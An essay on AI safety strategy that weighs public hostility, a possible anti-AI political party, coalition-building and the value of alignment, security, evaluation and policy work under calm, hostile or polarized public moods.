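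Public hostility might also shift AI work toward government. McGuire describes how AI helped the US military identify targets in Iran in seconds instead of hours or days, and considers America's lead in AI essential to national security. Consumers can't boycott a classified targeting system as they can a chatbot, so a company that lost consumer revenue could replace some of it with military contracts, which would come with more secrecy.

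Moving abroad is slower because large data centers are hard to relocate. According to Brookings, American technology companies were already signing contracts worth billions of dollars in the Middle East in May 2025, so their plans to build there can't simply be a response to later protests. Slowing only the leading American companies could also help developers of open-weight models catch up. Anyone can download these models and remove their safeguards, and governments can't recall downloaded copies.

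So far, fear of misuse explains companies' decisions to withhold models better than fear of public backlash does. McGuire notes that American companies withheld their most advanced models because they feared misuse, though no law required it. Withholding a model from the public may reduce risk if independent evaluators can examine it and staff can report problems. Without those safeguards, it mostly limits what people outside the company know about the model.

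### If a radical party takes up the cause

Safety advocates may not get to choose how politicians use public anger. *Artificial Debates* predicts that an opportunistic political force will organize opposition to AI around a demand to ban it, because simple, radical messages spread more easily than careful ones and many voters already dislike AI but have no party to represent them. In a British survey, the two most hostile groups made up 45% of the population, and even the group friendliest to AI was about evenly split between excitement and concern. The essay also argues that the industry has called AI inevitable without making a convincing case for it.

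Results from the United States are mixed. Voters passed most of the data center bans put to them in 2026, but Stacy Garrity lost in Pennsylvania despite promising a full pause, and protections were more popular than a halt in Navigator Research's message test. A radical message therefore doesn't always win, even when most people dislike the industry.

If one party adopted a ban, the other might defend AI companies more strongly, including against rules on dangerous models. A ban could also be brief. *Artificial Debates* mentions that the United States outlawed alcohol for 13 years, although many people liked it. Prohibition shows that a democracy can ban something popular, but also that a later majority can make it legal again.

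Some people want to build a broader movement before such a party does. *ai safety needs a different kind of movement* proposes a coalition that would oppose concentrated power and recruit in town halls, unions and churches. John Sherman of the AI Risk Network told Transformer that the movement should approach people worried about their children or a nearby data center and "make unsafe AI bad for business". The researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares long regarded mass persuasion as a distraction but have since turned to public outreach.

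Sherman's case illustrates Leicht's worry about guilt by association. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him to lead public engagement, when recordings surfaced of him saying that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language. Leicht would instead rely on narrower groups such as Encode, which combined youth advocacy with support for laws against child sexual abuse material. These groups can campaign for a specific law without every safety researcher having to answer for what the groups say.

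Narrow groups are less likely to lose control of their message, but they may be too weak to win the larger measures that some safety plans need. An international slowdown would probably require support from millions of people who will never join a group about AI. Existing unions, churches and parent groups could supply some of that support while keeping their own leaders and their own reasons for taking part. This would also make it harder for opponents to call the effort artificial.

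### Safety work under three public moods

Nobody knows how the public will feel about AI when it becomes most dangerous. Attention might fade, leaving the public fairly calm. People in both parties might become much more hostile to AI. Or opinion might polarize, with one party opposing AI and the other defending it.

| Safety work | Calm public | Hostile public | Polarized public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
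| Research on alignment and control | High value, because developers need working methods | High value, since extra time helps only if someone uses it | High value, though public funding may depend on who governs |
| Security for models and test environments | High value, because theft and escape don't depend on politics | High value, since more models may stay internal | High value, and both parties can support it on national security grounds |
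| Outside evaluators and incident reporting | Useful, but companies can refuse | Very high value, because companies have more reason to hide accidents | High value if both parties trust the evaluators |
| Draft laws on dangerous models | Moderate value until Congress pays attention | Very high value, because Congress may act quickly | High value with sponsors from both parties, low with one |
| Ways to verify an international deal | Moderate value, since they take years to develop | Very high value if voters demand a slowdown | High value, because a deal must survive a change of government |
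| Voluntary pauses | Depends on companies' leaders | More likely, but may be partly for show | May look like support for one party |
| Data center moratoria | Hard to pass | Easier to pass, but cause limited delay | Likely in some states, with repeal possible later |
| A mass movement for safety | Hard to recruit for | Grows easily but may change its aims | Could tie safety to one party |

The items in the first three rows keep most of their value whatever the public does. Draft laws and verification are worth more if the public turns hostile, but people have to prepare them beforehand. Amodei argues that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Researchers can learn far more from current models, so delay is worth more now, provided they have the staff, compute and access to use the extra time.

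The case for a mass movement depends much more on guessing the public mood correctly. Suppose that a movement would be worth 9 points under a hostile public and 1 point otherwise, while work on evaluators would be worth 5 points in every case. If *h* is the chance of a hostile public, the movement is the better choice only when

9*h* + 1(1 − *h*) > 5

or when *h* is more than 50%. If a movement could backfire under a polarized public and be worth −3 points, it would need better odds. With a 20% chance of polarization, *h* would have to be at least 60%. The scores are invented, but they show that a strategy can have the highest possible payoff and still be a poor bet.

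An organization doesn't have to put all its effort into one strategy, since technical researchers are rarely the best people to organize a town meeting and campaigners can't easily switch to securing model weights. It is harder to decide how closely to connect the technical work with the campaigning. Evaluators need the trust of both political parties and the companies, so they have good reason to stay out of election campaigns even if they hope those campaigns succeed.
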